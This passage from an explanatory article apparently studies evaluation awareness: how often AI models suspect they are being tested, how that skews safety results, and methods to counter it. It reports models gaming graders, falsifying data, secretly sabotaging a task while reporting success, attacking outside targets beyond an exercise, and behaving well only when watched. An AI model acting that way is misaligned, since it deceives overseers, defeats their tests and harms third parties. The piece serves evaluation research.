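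Metagaming became more common while o3 was learning to solve harder problems, before any safety training. Training may favour metagaming because a model that guesses correctly how a grader works can earn more reward, as it can by cheating on coding tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since in a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

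Later training had different effects in different scenarios. In the records scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs by release, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model adopted better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In another scenario, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored too well. Metagaming there rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

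The researchers found metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures come from different models and aren't directly comparable with the test results. But if models voice such thoughts often in tests and rarely in real use, the worked example may be too high in assuming that the agent suspects 10 percent of real episodes are tests. A lower share would make the gap slightly larger.

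### Awareness in recent models

Published rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in about 13 percent of Anthropic's automated audits, 16.6 percent of scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and 58 percent of Apollo's. The model mentioned tests more often than its predecessors did, but it was no better than they were when AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use. It may therefore have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

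By September 2026, test awareness was common enough to make some results uninformative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo gave models a chance to falsify data in a research task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, though, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

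The true level of awareness may be higher. The news site Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions tests much more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activations largely separate tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words.

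Developers sometimes decide that a test's full results are not worth reporting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves out the full results of a blackmail scenario and two similarly extreme ones. The model often mentioned being tested in all three, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

### Awareness can make results look worse

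An agent might also misbehave more when it suspects a test, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Suppose it misbehaves in 5 percent of the episodes it thinks are tests and 1 percent of those it thinks are real. With the same suspicion rates as before, it would misbehave in 4.2 percent of test episodes and 1.4 percent of episodes in deployment.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside targets, for example by slipping malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not rule out that Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a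 simulation, in which case these results greatly overstate the danger.

But a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real company. A model that is harmless whenever it recognizes that a situation is real can still cause harm when it makes this mistake.

In other cases, suspicion seems to make little difference. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional research job that included an experiment they might object to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and it sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to tell whether awareness had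 an effect, but voicing a suspicion didn't stop the model from misbehaving.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The most obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's automated audits now reject some implausible scenarios. Without this filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5's test-awareness scores were about 25 percent higher.

A scenario that seems realistic to a person can seem fake to a model. Hobbhahn recalls that Apollo wanted to tell o4-mini about its successor, but the model would only accept GPT-5 as the successor's name, so the team had to rewrite the scenario. Models can also be confused about the date, so a correct date may look suspicious to them. Testers then have to fit the scenario to the model's mistaken beliefs, which makes it less like the situation the model will meet after release.

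Replaying real conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, avoids much of this problem, but adding simulated tools can bring back some suspicion. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI gives more weight to a different test, in which another model mistook the simulated version of a task for the real one 42.6 percent of the time.

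Developers can also watch how a model behaves in actual use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had its staff use early versions for ordinary engineering work and ran a monitor on about a tenth of the model's actions. The monitor found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. This is reassuring about everyday work, where the model has little reason to suspect a test. It is weaker evidence about blackmail or sabotage, because ordinary engineering rarely gives a model a strong motive for either, and scenarios that do tend to look contrived.

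### Measuring what the model doesn't write

A developer can exclude the runs in which the agent mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with the replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53 percent for all tasks. Openly stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain why Astra did better.

Removing the episodes that mention a test works poorly if the agent keeps many of its suspicions to itself. Suppose the agent in the worked example mentions only half of them. The developer then removes 40 percent of the test episodes, but in two thirds of the remaining 60 percent the agent still suspects a test without saying so. The measured rate rises only from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, far below the 4.5 percent in deployment.

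Researchers could check whether these unstated suspicions affect behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If misbehaviour rises when they suppress directions related to testing, but not when they suppress random ones, the original result probably overstated the model's safety. If nothing changes, the experiment is less informative, because the chosen directions may not capture the model's belief that it is being tested. The different results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 show that a method can be informative for one model and confusing for another.

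Training a model not to mention tests could hide its suspicion that it is being tested without removing it. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could have this effect. OpenAI therefore wants to check other detection methods against the suspicions that models still write down, before these become harder to see.

### A model that always suspects a test

If an agent suspects a test in every episode, real or simulated, and behaves well whenever it suspects one, its test results will match its behaviour after release. From the user's point of view, that agent is safe. Anthropic makes a related argument that, in strange situations, a model that voices doubts is safer than one that plays along with something harmful.

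An agent that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may stop when that belief changes. OpenAI notes that a model might behave well where it expects monitoring but misbehave in a service that keeps few records because its customers' data is sensitive. Suppose an agent concludes that nobody is watching in one real episode in 1,000, and misbehaves in 5 percent of those. A test in which it always suspects observation would find no failures, while a service with a million episodes a day would have about 50 daily.
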